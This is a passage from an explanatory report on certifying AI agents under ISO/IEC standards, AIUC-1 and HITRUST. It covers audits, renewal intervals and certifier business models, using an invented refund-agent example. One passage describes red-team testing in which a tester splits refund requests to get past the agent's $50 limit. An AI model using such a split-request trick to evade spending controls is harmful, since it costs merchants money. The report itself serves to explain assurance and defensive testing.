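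Both sides then sign a legally enforceable contract. Harrow has to give the assessors access to its records, premises, equipment and staff, tell Northgate promptly about changes that could affect its compliance, and keep a record of complaints. Because the product is an AI agent, the contract also needs terms that a general product standard doesn't spell out. Harrow agrees not to change version 4.2 during the tests and to supply a copy that runs in a fake shop, with 2,000 made-up orders and no real money. Northgate agrees to read the source code only on Harrow's computers.

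ISO/IEC 17065 also requires the client to arrange any access to its subcontractors that the assessors need. This is harder, because Harrow rents its language model from a large AI company that has little reason to open its records to a small customer's certifier. Northgate can test how the model behaves inside the agent, but for anything beyond that it depends on what the AI company chooses to release.

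### Documents, tests and interviews

The audit of a management system has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, talk to staff and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. They report any concerns that could later become nonconformities. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no fixed gap between the stages, because the company needs time to deal with those concerns. Poor results in stage 1 can postpone or cancel stage 2. In stage 2, the auditors visit the company to see whether the system works in practice. They interview people, watch them work and sample records. The visit can include remote access to electronic sites, which suits a software company.

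The certifier must work out how much time the audit needs and record its reasons. According to Standards Malaysia's edition, technical experts can't act as auditors, and their hours don't count towards the audit's length. A certifier that brings in a machine-learning engineer for a day therefore still needs an auditor who understands enough to use the engineer's advice. The competence requirements in ISO/IEC 42006 are presumably meant to help with this.

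ISO/IEC 17021-1 also includes a note that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. The auditors check whether the company's management system enables it to meet its legal duties, not whether it has met each of them. A company that needs an audit under an AI law can't assume that its management-system certificate will meet that requirement.

ISO/IEC 17065 has no two-stage rule for products, so the certifier plans the evaluation and chooses the order. It can run tests itself or hire a laboratory, but the testers must meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories. It may rely on results produced before the application only if it takes responsibility for them and is satisfied that whoever produced them was fit to do so. Under AIUC-1, the main evidence about weapons risks comes from the developer of the underlying model. A certifier working to ISO/IEC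 17065 would have to take responsibility for such results if it relied on them.

Northgate spends a week reviewing Harrow's documents and notices that the plan for handling mistaken refunds names a manager who left in June. Then the testers test the agent in the fake shop. The agent may refund up to $50 without human approval. A tester posing as a customer buys a $120 coat and asks for $40 back because of a loose button, then $40 for a stain, then $40 for late delivery, and the agent pays all three refunds.

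When the auditors ask about the problem in interviews, an engineer explains that the $50 limit is in the agent's written instructions and applies to each refund separately. The auditors sample 300 refunds from real shops and find two customers who got around the limit in the same way. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires audit leaders to tell the client when the evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk. Northgate follows the same practice for products, so it tells Harrow that afternoon.

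### Findings, corrections and retests

Auditors working to ISO/IEC 17021-1 must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, along with the evidence. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor otherwise, although several minor ones about the same requirement can add up to a major one. Auditors must not list a nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement. They also must not suggest its cause or solution, because they would then be checking their own advice at the retest.

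Before granting a management-system certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity. For a minor one, the company needs only an acceptable plan to correct it, so it can be certified with small faults still uncorrected. ISO/IEC 17065, which covers product certification, doesn't use these grades. The certifier tells the client about every nonconformity and can issue the certificate only when the client has fulfilled the certification requirements, so a product scheme needs its own rule on whether any nonconformity can remain uncorrected when the certificate is issued.

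Northgate's scheme uses both grades and requires corrections for both. Northgate records the split refunds as a major nonconformity, because the limit is the agent's main protection against fraud, and the outdated plan as a minor one. Harrow names a new owner for the plan the same day. It also moves the refund limit into the payment system, which now blocks any refund that would take an order's total refunds above $50 unless a human approves it. Harrow chooses this over instructing the agent to add up earlier payments, because a persuasive customer might talk the agent out of that too.

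Under ISO/IEC 17065, the certifier explains which extra tests it needs and, if the client agrees, repeats that part of the evaluation. The correction created a new version, 4.3, so repeating the failed conversation wouldn't be enough. Northgate's testers write 600 new attempts to exceed the limit and send oversized refund requests straight to the payment system. They also rerun a sample of the tests that version 4.2 passed, in case the change broke something else. Version 4.3 passes all of these tests.

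If a certifier working to ISO/IEC 17021-1 can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the last day of stage 2 of the audit, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending a certificate. Neither standard limits the number of retests, so a scheme must set its own limit to prevent companies from retesting until they pass by chance.

### Review and decision

Both standards require the decision on whether the agent passes to be made by someone who took no part in testing or auditing it. ISO/IEC 17065 also requires an independent review of all the results, which the decision-maker may carry out. ANAB, another American accreditation body, interprets the clause to mean that only the certifier can appoint the reviewer, who may work for another organisation. A small certifier could therefore bring in an outside AI security specialist for the review and still make the decision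 itself.

*Description of the certification procedure* (2026), by the German management-system certifier TÜV NORD, describes the same order. The certifier confirms that the audit team's information is sufficient and accepts the corrections, then makes its decision, and then issues the certificate.

A reviewer works from the file, so she can miss weak tests if it contains only totals. Northgate's reviewer asks for the conversations themselves and sees that Northgate's testers worked only in English. The Spanish results in the file come from Harrow's own staff, with no record of how they ran the tests. She recommends a certificate for English alone. A colleague who also took no part in the assessment approves this on November 9, eight weeks after Harrow applied.

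### What the certificate should say

Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certificate must identify the certifier, the client, the scope and the date of certification, and carry the signature or other authorisation of the person responsible. It needs an expiry date only if the certification runs for a set period. ISO/IEC 17021-1 always requires an expiry or renewal date, and also requires a unique code and the edition of the standard used for the certification.

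Neither list includes software versions, tools or underlying models, so an AI scheme has to require that information. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered. A certificate for "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer uses. Harrow's certificate, invented like the rest of the example, is more specific.

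| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Certificate | NG-0147, first issue |
| Certifier | Northgate Certification, 8 Quay Street, Baltimore |
| Client | Harrow Software, 31 Mill Lane, Portland, Oregon |
| Product | Harrow Refund Agent, version 4.3 |
| Underlying model | Tern 2, release of August 12, 2026 |
| Criteria | Retail Agent Criteria, second edition |
| Certified use | Refund requests from online shoppers, by text chat in English |
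| Permitted tools | Look up the current customer's order; issue a refund; pass the customer to a human |
| Refund limit | $50 per order without human approval; the payment system enforces the limit |
| Exclusions | Changes to bank accounts; Spanish and all other languages; voice calls; tools that a shop adds; any other version or model |
| Conditions for the shop | Keep the payment limit switched on; give the agent a login that opens only the current customer's orders |
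| Assessment | September 28 to October 30, 2026; one major nonconformity (split refunds), corrected before certification |
| Date of certification | November 9, 2026 |
| Expiry date | November 8, 2027 |
| Authorisation | Signature of Northgate's decision-maker; link to the register entry |

A buyer should read the exclusions first. A shop with Spanish-speaking customers can still use the agent, but the certificate is no evidence of how the agent will treat them. Neither standard requires the certificate to mention a corrected failure, and most companies would rather leave it out. Including the failure here is useful because the shop then knows to check that the new limit works in its own payment system.

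Northgate then adds the agent to its public register. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the certifier must keep a list of certified products, the criteria they meet and the clients, but each scheme determines how much of that list is public. At a minimum, the certifier must confirm on request whether a given certificate is valid.

Companies can also show their AIUC-1 certification in the Cloud Security Alliance's public STAR Registry, which AIUC doesn't run. In June 2026, the Alliance announced that certified companies already listed there could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Because the mark is optional and limited to listed companies, a missing mark doesn't show that an agent lacks a certificate.

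### How AIUC-1 divides the work

AIUC shares the AIUC-1 certification process with audit firms that it accredits. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first of these firms, describes four steps that take most companies four to eight weeks. First, AIUC compares the company's policies, safeguards and test procedures with the standard. It then works with the company to fill the gaps, including technical ones. Next, AIUC runs the technical tests. Finally, Schellman carries out the audit, describing its role as "an independent assessor only".

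Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes a larger role for the auditor. Sensiba, whose accreditation is still provisional, defines the scope with the company, reviews the agent's architecture, collects evidence and looks for gaps before testing begins. It later combines the test results with the other evidence in its report to AIUC. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers only an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and controls. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore have gone through somewhat different procedures, so a buyer should ask who carried out each part.

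The documentary evidence gets a second check, because the firm that audits it doesn't issue the certificate. The technical testing is less separate from the certification decision. According to Schellman, AIUC helps a company close gaps in its safeguards and then tests them, and AIUC also issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 would allow one organisation to test and decide if different people did each job, but it would not allow the certifier to help design the product, which it classes as consultancy. Whether AIUC's role would be allowed therefore depends on whether its staff explain what is missing or help to build it. Since AIUC accredits its own auditors, no outside accreditation body is responsible for checking this.

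### Refusal and appeal

A certifier can turn a company down at the start, if the certifier can't do the work, or at the end, if the evidence falls short. Either way, it must give the company its reasons. It generally can't tell anyone else, because the standards treat what it learns about a client as confidential. A rejected company can therefore try another certifier, which may never hear of the refusal. Standards Malaysia's edition requires applicants to disclose consultants but not earlier refusals. A scheme could fix this by making applicants declare past refusals and letting certifiers confirm them with one another.

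A company that disagrees with a decision can appeal, but the appeal goes to the certifier itself. The certifier must give the case to people who had no part in the assessment or the decision. ISO/IEC 17065 also excludes anyone who has worked for the company or advised it in the previous two years. The certifier has to acknowledge the appeal and give formal notice of the result, but neither standard sets a deadline.

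Harrow appeals against the exclusion of Spanish because its staff ran 400 Spanish conversations without a failure. The panel rejects the appeal. A certifier may use tests from a client's own laboratory only if it manages them in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence, and Northgate has no such records. Harrow can still pay for independent tests in Spanish and apply for a wider scope.

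A shop that thinks Northgate was too lenient would normally file a complaint instead. People with no previous involvement must resolve complaints too. For management systems, the certifier, the complainant and the certified company decide together how much of the outcome, if any, to make public.

### Confidential reports and misleading marks

The audit report contains much of what a careful buyer wants to know, but the buyer has no right to see it. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier owns the report, gives the company a copy and needs the company's written consent to show it to anyone else. Under AIUC-1, the certified company receives the report with the certificate, according to Fin's glossary page. A shop therefore has to ask Harrow for it. Harrow has good reason to be careful, since the report describes its code and quotes prompts that fooled the agent, but it could share a copy without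 those details under a confidentiality agreement.

Secrecy is harder to defend when assessors find a danger to other people. If Harrow had withdrawn its application without correcting the split refunds, Northgate could not have warned the shops using version 4.2 unless the law required it or the contract allowed it. Those shops would have lost some money, but the same silence about an agent that gives medical advice could injure patients. Contracts for riskier products should therefore specify which findings the certifier may report to customers or the authorities.

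Companies can also advertise a sound certificate in misleading ways. ISO/IEC 17065 requires clients to keep their claims within the certificate's scope and to copy certification documents in full or as the scheme specifies, so Harrow can't simply crop out the exclusions. The rules for management-system marks are stricter. A company can't put such a mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that people might take as a claim about the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 badge in an agent's chat window would probably break this rule.

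In December, Harrow's home page advertises "independently certified safe AI" above a list of products that includes an untested hiring agent. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certifier to take suitable action against misleading claims. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives examples of such action, including requests for correction, suspension, withdrawal, publication of the offence and legal action. Northgate first asks Harrow to correct the claim, and Harrow changes the line to "Harrow Refund Agent 4.3 holds certificate NG-0147", with a link to the register.

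## How often should a certificate be renewed?

Harrow's certificate expires on November 8, 2027, but it could stop matching the product long before then. If Harrow replaces the underlying language model in January, the certificate will still have ten months left, but shops will be using an agent that Northgate never tested.

### What can make a certificate untrue

The model interprets the customer's message and chooses which tool to use, so a new version can invalidate a test result even if Harrow hasn't changed its own code. New tools and permissions can matter just as much. A trick that gains an attacker little when refunds are limited to $50 could be costly if the agent can also change bank accounts. Schellman points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on its context and on the responses it receives from other systems. A shop that installs a new order database could therefore change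 how the agent acts, even if Harrow releases nothing new.

The agent's use can change too. Northgate tested the agent on refund requests from online shoppers. If a pharmacy adopts it and customers ask it whether they can take a returned medicine, those tests are poor evidence of how it will answer.

New attacks can make a certificate less useful even when the product and its use stay the same. An agent may resist every attack the testers knew in October, then fail against one published in March. The certificate is still an accurate record of the October tests, but a buyer in March wants to know whether the agent resists the attacks known by then.

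A certificate also remains true after the criteria are revised, since Harrow did meet the second edition of the Retail Agent Criteria, but it is worth less once a third edition requires more. Fin notes that AIUC updates its standard every quarter and advises buyers to check which version the auditors used. Near the end of its 12 months, a certificate may be three or four versions behind. That may not matter much if the revisions only tidied up the text, as when AIUC merged two requirements into others in early 2026, but it would matter more if they added a test for a new kind of attack.

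### Surveillance, recertification and loss of a certificate

Surveillance means checks made while a certificate is in force. For management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year, except in recertification years. Auditors check how the company handled earlier nonconformities and complaints, what has changed, and whether it uses its certification mark properly. ISO/IEC 17065 mostly leaves surveillance up to each product scheme, but requires it if the company is allowed to keep putting the certifier's mark on its products.

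Recertification is a new assessment and decision that gives the certificate a new expiry date. A reassessment triggered by a change has no fixed date and may cover only part of the product. *Changes that affect the certificate*, from the healthcare certifier AACI, requires clients to report changes that could affect their certificates. AACI then decides whether to do more auditing, and the certificate's scope may grow or shrink. This process relies on clients to report changes, and a client that expects trouble has a reason not to.

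Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier must suspend a company's certificate if the company's management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or if the company won't allow audits as often as required. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which normally lasts no more than six months. If the company doesn't fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or removes the affected part from its scope.

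HITRUST writes similar conditions into its certification letters. In a sample letter for its one-year AI certificate, HITRUST (2025) makes the certificate valid only if nobody has gained unauthorised access to the assessed systems or their data and the company has made no significant change that might affect its ability to meet the criteria. If either condition fails, HITRUST investigates and may revoke the certificate. A letter on IBM's website, for a two-year general security certificate, has a narrower condition that covers only breaches the law requires the company to report. An intrusion too small to require a report could therefore trigger an investigation of the AI certificate but not the general one.

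A buyer can't tell from an old copy of a letter whether the certificate is still valid. AIUC suggests that assurance records state whether a system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. A public register could show this status and the date it last changed.

### The cycles in use

According to Fin, an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor needs technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. AIUC's requirements set this interval for every kind of outside test except deliberate attacks, but the general rule presumably covers those too. Auditors review a vendor's operational controls only once a year, according to a consultancy's listing on AWS. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

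HITRUST's AI certificate lasts as long as the general security certificate it accompanies. HITRUST (2024) offers a one-year version, called ai1, and a two-year version, called ai2, which requires an interim assessment by the first anniversary. A company that fails to earn the general certificate doesn't get the AI certificate either.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates follow the three-year cycle in ISO/IEC 17021-1. startiso's *Module 5*, a training course, puts the first surveillance audit at 9–12 months after certification and the second at 21–24 months.

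The EU AI Act limits how long certificates can last when they come from notified bodies, the certifiers that governments approve to carry out assessments under EU law. The European Commission's *Article 44* sets the limit at five years for AI systems covered by Annex I, which lists EU product laws such as those on medical devices, and four years for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification. The notified body can extend a certificate only after a reassessment.

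| Certificate | What it covers | Validity | Checks before expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | 12 months | Technical tests at least every three months |
| HITRUST ai1 | Security of a deployed AI system | One year | Investigation after an intrusion or significant change |
| HITRUST ai2 | Security of a deployed AI system | Two years | Interim assessment by the first anniversary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management system | Three years | Surveillance audit every year |
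| EU AI Act, Annex III | An AI system for a listed high-risk use | Up to four years | Periodic audits of the provider's quality management; assessment of changes |
| EU AI Act, Annex I | An AI system covered by listed EU product laws | Up to five years | Depends on the product law |

A long renewal period makes more sense for a management system than for an agent. A company's procedure for approving new models can stay the same for three years while the models change many times. Some product schemes also have long cycles, though. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that UL's AI certificates last three years, with annual surveillance, and that a change to the product can lead to suspension without notice.

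The Act's rules about changes to a system make the EU's long limits less lax than they look. According to springlex's *Annex 7*, an unofficial copy of the assessment procedure, a provider must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its existing certificate.

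The consequences of expiry also depend on whether the law requires the certificate. A provider that needs an EU certificate by law can't keep selling the system without one, whereas Harrow can keep selling its agent after its voluntary certificate lapses. Where a law requires an annual audit, as in Illinois, renewing a certificate doesn't automatically meet that requirement.

### Is a year too long?

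On November 20, 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software. If the doubling time stays the same, the frontier time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. It would grow about 1.8-fold in three months, tenfold in 12, and a thousandfold over the three years of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although the trend can't be relied on to last that long.

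These figures compare successive models, so the model inside Harrow's agent won't become ten times as capable in a year. The growth matters if Harrow switches to a newer model, or if attackers use newer models to look for weaknesses in the old one.

The measurements are also rough. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range is more than a year's growth at the current rate. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". A trend across many models is more reliable than one estimate, but the 3.6-month doubling time is only approximate. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the frontier would still grow about 3.2-fold in a year.

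The effect of this growth on a refund agent is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers, and may not extend to other work. A tenfold longer time horizon also doesn't imply ten times as many leaks, since a newer model may be better at resisting tricks. METR's figures are a good reason not to assume that last year's test results apply to this year's model, but a scheme owner can't use them to choose between a six-month and a 12-month renewal period.

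To set a renewal interval, it helps to know how often the agent changes. Suppose changes that matter happen at random, λ times a year on average, and the certifier tests the agent every T years. The chance that no such change has happened t years after a test is e^(−λt). On average, customers therefore use the tested version for a fraction (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) of the time between tests.

| Changes that matter, per year | Tested version in use, annual tests | Tested version in use, quarterly tests |
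|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 88% |
| 3 | 32% | 70% |
| 12 | 8% | 32% |

Annual tests are tolerable if a product has one important change a year. If it has three, customers spend about two-thirds of their time with a version the certifier hasn't tested. Quarterly tests help a lot, but they are too infrequent for a product that changes every month. The table also makes AIUC-1 look better than it is, because the standard's quarterly tests don't repeat the annual review of operational controls.

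### Fixed dates, monitoring and change triggers

Annual renewal is relatively cheap and easy to understand. A buyer can put the expiry date in a calendar, and certificates that cover the same period are easier to compare. Annual renewal also makes the certifier re-examine a product even if the vendor has reported no changes. But the vendor knows the date in advance, so Harrow could pass in November and switch to a cheaper, less safe model in December. Annual checks alone wouldn't detect the change for 11 months.

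Continuous monitoring can find problems much sooner than quarterly testing. Suppose Harrow's agent handles 40,000 conversations a month, and an update makes it leak personal data in one conversation out of 2,000, or 20 times a month. A quarterly test with 1,000 ordinary conversations has a 39% chance of producing at least one leak. A monitor that detects half of all leaks would raise about ten alerts a month, and the first would probably come within a few days.

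By then, though, the leak has harmed a customer. The monitor also misses whatever its designers didn't think to look for, and if Harrow runs it, Northgate has to trust Harrow to pass on the alerts. Giving an outside certifier constant access instead would raise privacy problems. AIUC-1 requires vendors to log what their agents do but makes monitoring across risk categories optional, which seems too lenient for an agent that handles money.

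Reassessment after a change focuses effort where it is most likely to be needed, but someone has to decide which changes require it. Under AIUC-1, the vendor documents which changes need formal review. myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing*, an unofficial copy of another requirement, calls for the vendor to test those changes internally before release. A vendor that lists fewer changes therefore has less to test. Outside testers might not see the new version for almost three months.

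Change triggers can also discourage repairs. If every new version means a bill and a two-week wait, Harrow may put off fixing a security flaw. A scheme should let vendors release urgent fixes at once and have them tested afterwards. Change triggers also don't prompt a reassessment when attackers improve but the product stays the same.

The cost of renewal depends on how much of the assessment the certifier repeats. If a full assessment costs $40,000 and a targeted one $8,000 (invented prices), certifying a product that has three important changes a year costs $40,000 under annual renewal alone. Adding a targeted assessment after each change brings the total to $64,000, while adding a full assessment each time brings it to $160,000. The extra $24,000 for targeted assessments looks worthwhile for an agent that can spend money or open private records, but probably not for one that only answers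 questions about opening hours.

Some guidance already combines regular audits with extra ones when circumstances change. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for independent audits at least every 12 months, and also after significant changes or when new risks emerge.

### What to repeat and what to carry over

An annual recertification should repeat the attacks with new prompts and any techniques that have appeared since the last assessment. It should also take a new sample of records from real use, because last year's logs can't show whether Harrow's staff still review suspicious refunds. Northgate also needs to check the permissions again, because temporary access for an engineer tends to become permanent.

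Other evidence can carry over. If Harrow's refund policy hasn't changed, the auditors don't need to analyse it from scratch, though they should check that staff still follow it. Northgate can also reuse its description of how the agent's parts fit together after confirming that it is still accurate. For management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires recertification auditors to consider the company's performance over the whole cycle and review earlier surveillance reports. They may need to repeat the stage 1 review if the company or its circumstances have changed significantly.

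After a change, AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment if the vendor can show which parts of the system the change doesn't affect. For example, the payment system enforces the refund limit in Harrow's agent, so a new language model can't raise it. Northgate can carry over its tests of oversized refund requests after confirming that the payment code is the same. It must rerun its tests of what the agent says to customers, because the new model writes all of those messages.

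A full reassessment is necessary when nobody can say with confidence which earlier results a change affects. If Harrow lets the agent remember customers between conversations and pass work to other agents, the change could affect almost all of them. The same applies if Harrow rebuilds the product or starts selling it for a very different use, such as medical advice. A serious incident should also lead to a full reassessment if the original tests should have caught the problem, because those tests are then in doubt.

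Small changes can also add up. Ten edits to the agent's instructions may together produce a different agent, even if none would justify a new assessment alone. A scheme could deal with this by limiting the carryover of evidence, for instance by allowing each result to carry over only once.

### When another company updates the model

AIUC defines a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the approved limits on what the system may do, or an earlier assurance conclusion. Its list of possible triggers includes changes to the model's version, provider, fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) and safety settings. The definition is sensible but hard for Harrow to apply, because Harrow rents its model, Tern 2, from a company that may not explain what it has changed.

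For an agent like Harrow's, a workable rule is to treat any change to the underlying model as material until tests show otherwise. This would cover a new version number, new safety settings, or a new way of routing requests between models under the same name, but not a change that affects only the model's price. Harrow would have to show that the agent still passes tests agreed in advance, and Northgate wouldn't have to show that something has gone wrong.

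The rule works best if the model's developer lets Harrow stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one in its fake shop, before any real customer uses it. But developers eventually retire old versions, so Harrow also needs enough warning to finish the tests. AIUC recommends that authorities and industry work towards consistent change notices from AI providers, which would help small vendors that have little power to negotiate their own.

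Harrow can look for unannounced changes by sending the agent the same 500 requests every night. If the agent normally mishandles about ten of them and one night mishandles 30, something has probably changed. Changes in the rate of rare failures are much harder to detect. If the rate rises from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, the expected number of failures per night goes from 0.5 to 1.5, and Harrow would need many nights of results to be confident of the difference.

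Suppose the developer announces in January that it will replace Tern 2 at the end of March. Harrow tells Northgate, moves a test copy of the agent to the new model and pays for a targeted reassessment. Northgate repeats the conversations and attacks, carries over the results of the payment limit tests and issues a revised certificate that names the new model. The expiry date remains November 8, 2027, because Northgate hasn't repeated the rest of the audit. If Harrow switches models without telling anyone, Northgate should suspend the certificate until it has tested the new version.

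## How does a certifier make money?

A certifier's basic income comes from fees paid by the companies it assesses. Harrow pays Northgate for the first assessment, for each renewal and for extra tests when the language model inside Harrow's agent changes. A scheme owner can also charge for its criteria, for the use of its mark, and for training or accrediting auditors. AIUC also earns money from insurance.

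### Fees and published prices

Few of these prices are public. Schellman's *ISO 42001* (2025) gives ranges for audits of AI management systems. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) is more detailed, but it covers assessments under the EU AI Act, not voluntary certificates. BSI was still working towards designation as a notified body when it published the list. AICPA & CIMA, an accountants' organisation, publishes prices for its training and guides.

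AIUC-1 has no list price, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing. The cost depends on the size of the deployment, the choice of auditor and the number of gaps the vendor has to close. HITRUST requires a "report credit" for each AI assessment a company submits, and tells companies to ask its staff how to get one.

| Source of income | Published price |
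|---|---|
| First audit, ISO/IEC 42001 | Schellman: from the $20,000s to the $40,000s (February 2025) |
| Yearly surveillance, ISO/IEC 42001 | Schellman: $13,000 to $20,000 or more (February 2025) |
| Application, EU AI Act | BSI: €6,535 to €10,890, depending on the number of sites (October 2025) |
| Review of technical documents, data and models, EU AI Act | BSI: €4,356 a day, for at least three days (October 2025) |
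| Keeping a certificate in force, EU AI Act | BSI: €2,720 to €9,630 a year (October 2025) |
| Changing a certificate, EU AI Act | BSI: €1,088 for each reissue (October 2025) |
| AIUC-1 assessment, testing and renewal | Not public |
| Training for auditors of service companies | AICPA & CIMA: $1,535 to $2,135 for a two-day course (December 2026) |
| Guidance for those auditors | AICPA & CIMA: $75 to $95 for an online subscription to one guide (2026) |
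| Accreditation of AIUC-1 auditors; insurance commission | Not public |

At Schellman's prices, a three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate costs roughly $46,000 to $80,000, though the upper figure could be somewhat higher. BSI's price list allows a closer estimate. Suppose a single-site company needs five days of quality management auditing, at €2,390 a day, and five days of technical review. With the application fee and the lowest annual fee, the first year costs €42,985. BSI's 15% discount for small companies reduces that to about €36,500.

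BSI keeps the application fee even if the application fails. It also charges €545 an hour for client support beyond the hours included in the annual fee. In a separate note on its ordinary certification work, BSI explains that its day rate covers the auditor's time, travel and reports but not the cost of maintaining the client's registration, so two quotes with the same day rate can lead to different bills.

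### What certification costs the certifier

Expert staff are probably a certifier's largest cost. BSI charges almost twice as much for reviewing technical documents, data and models as for auditing quality management. The gap is consistent with a shortage of people who understand both AI and auditing, although prices are only indirect evidence of costs. For a "dedicated" technical review, which has a more predictable schedule, BSI charges €10,925 a day.

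Computing is cheap by comparison, at least for an ordinary agent. If each of ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests had cost 50 cents to run (an invented figure), the whole set would have cost less than $3,000. Audits of frontier developers cost far more. Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for even the lightest one starts at $300,000.

The certifier also has to pay for its own accreditation, a cost BSI recovers partly through the annual fee. It needs insurance too, because a client or buyer may sue if it misses a serious fault. These costs don't rise much with each extra client, so a certifier with 200 clients spends far less on them per client than one with 20.

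### What a renewal is worth

A simple model shows why certifiers care so much about renewals. It assumes that Northgate wins 40 new clients a year, that a first assessment costs $30,000, that 85% of clients renew each year, and that a renewal costs half as much as the first assessment. The $30,000 fee is within Schellman's range, and the renewal price is realistic for an audit firm because Schellman also charges around half its first-year price in surveillance years. The 85% is closer to a guess. AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and its certificates last 12 months, so even its first clients have reached at most one renewal.

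Once the business has settled down, the number of renewals a year, R, is 85% of the previous year's 40 + R clients, so R = 0.85 × (40 + R), or about 227. Each new client renews about 5.7 times on average (0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + …), and at half price those renewals are worth about 2.8 first-year fees.

For the last row of the table, suppose that assessments cost the certifier 60% of its fees, and that accreditation, insurance, management and test tools cost another $1.2 million a year.

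| | 85% renew | 60% renew |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals a year | 227 | 60 |
| Total income | $4.6 million | $2.1 million |
| Share of income from renewals | 74% | 43% |
| Future renewals from one new client, in first-year fees | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| Profit or loss | $640,000 profit | $360,000 loss |

The number of new clients is the same in both columns. With 85% renewal, Northgate could afford to lose money on a first assessment to win a client. With 60%, it would probably have to raise its prices or find other work for its auditors. At the higher rate, failing an existing client would also cost Northgate that year's renewal and the expected later ones, worth $100,000 in all, which is a problem for its independence.

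Northgate would take a long time to reach the steady state, with only about 108 renewals in its fifth year. Renewal fees are also worth less today because they arrive later. If Northgate discounts future fees by 10% a year, a new client's renewals are worth 1.7 times the first-year fee instead of 2.8.

### The accredited audit firm

An audit firm sells its staff's time and applies criteria that others wrote. Schellman (2026) announced on February 3 that it was the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, and it also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba has a similar business. The accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. Sensiba (2026) announced on November 4 that its AIUC-1 accreditation had moved from provisional to full.

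For such a firm, AI certification is one more product to sell to existing clients. The Sensiba practice that does AI work also offers penetration tests, HITRUST assessments and audits against several security and privacy standards. Schellman notes that ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management. An auditor who already knows how a client handles internal audits and management reviews can therefore do the AI audit in fewer days than a newcomer. The firm can also start with very few AI clients, because its auditors have other work to do.

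The drawback is that income grows only as fast as the firm can hire. Rivals can also enter, since no audit firm owns the criteria. Aprio, another firm, gained accreditation in July 2026 to certify companies against the international AI governance standard (*Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, 2026). Competition should lower prices, but it may also reduce the number of days auditors spend on each client.

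The largest accounting firms also sell advice. When PwC UK (2025) launched its "Assurance for AI" service, it described the independent assurance as complementary to its existing advisory work but distinct from it. Such a firm may earn more from helping a company fix its controls than from checking them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans certifiers from selling management-system advice, so a firm that wants to do both has to keep the certifier separate.

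### The non-profit scheme owner

A non-profit can write the criteria and leave the assessments to others. The AICPA does this for SOC 2, an examination in which an accountant reports on how a service company protects its systems and data. Accounting firms carry out the examinations and collect the fees, while the AICPA can earn money from membership dues, courses and publications. SOC 2 produces a report rather than a certificate, but a certification scheme could be funded the same way.

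Publications alone would not support an AI scheme at the published prices. A thousand subscriptions at $95 would bring in $95,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one AI security specialist. A course taken by 300 auditors at the member price of $1,685 would bring in about $505,000, before teaching costs. A non-profit that wants to run its own adversarial tests therefore needs membership fees, grants or a share of every assessment fee.

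HITRUST uses something close to the last option. It approves outside assessors but does the quality checks, scoring and certification itself, according to its *Addressing the AI Security Chasm*. A central reviewer can notice an assessor whose clients always score well. But the scheme owner needs more reviewers as the number of assessments grows, and its income depends on the number of assessments, much as an audit firm's does.

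A scheme owner that earns its money from training and membership loses less income when a particular company fails an assessment, but it may be slow to change its criteria. The AICPA is consulting until mid-January on proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, according to the Journal of Accountancy, whereas AIUC revises its standard every quarter. Consultation gives auditors and their clients time to object, which is more useful for a stable subject such as access control than for attacks that appeared last month.

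### AIUC and the insurance link

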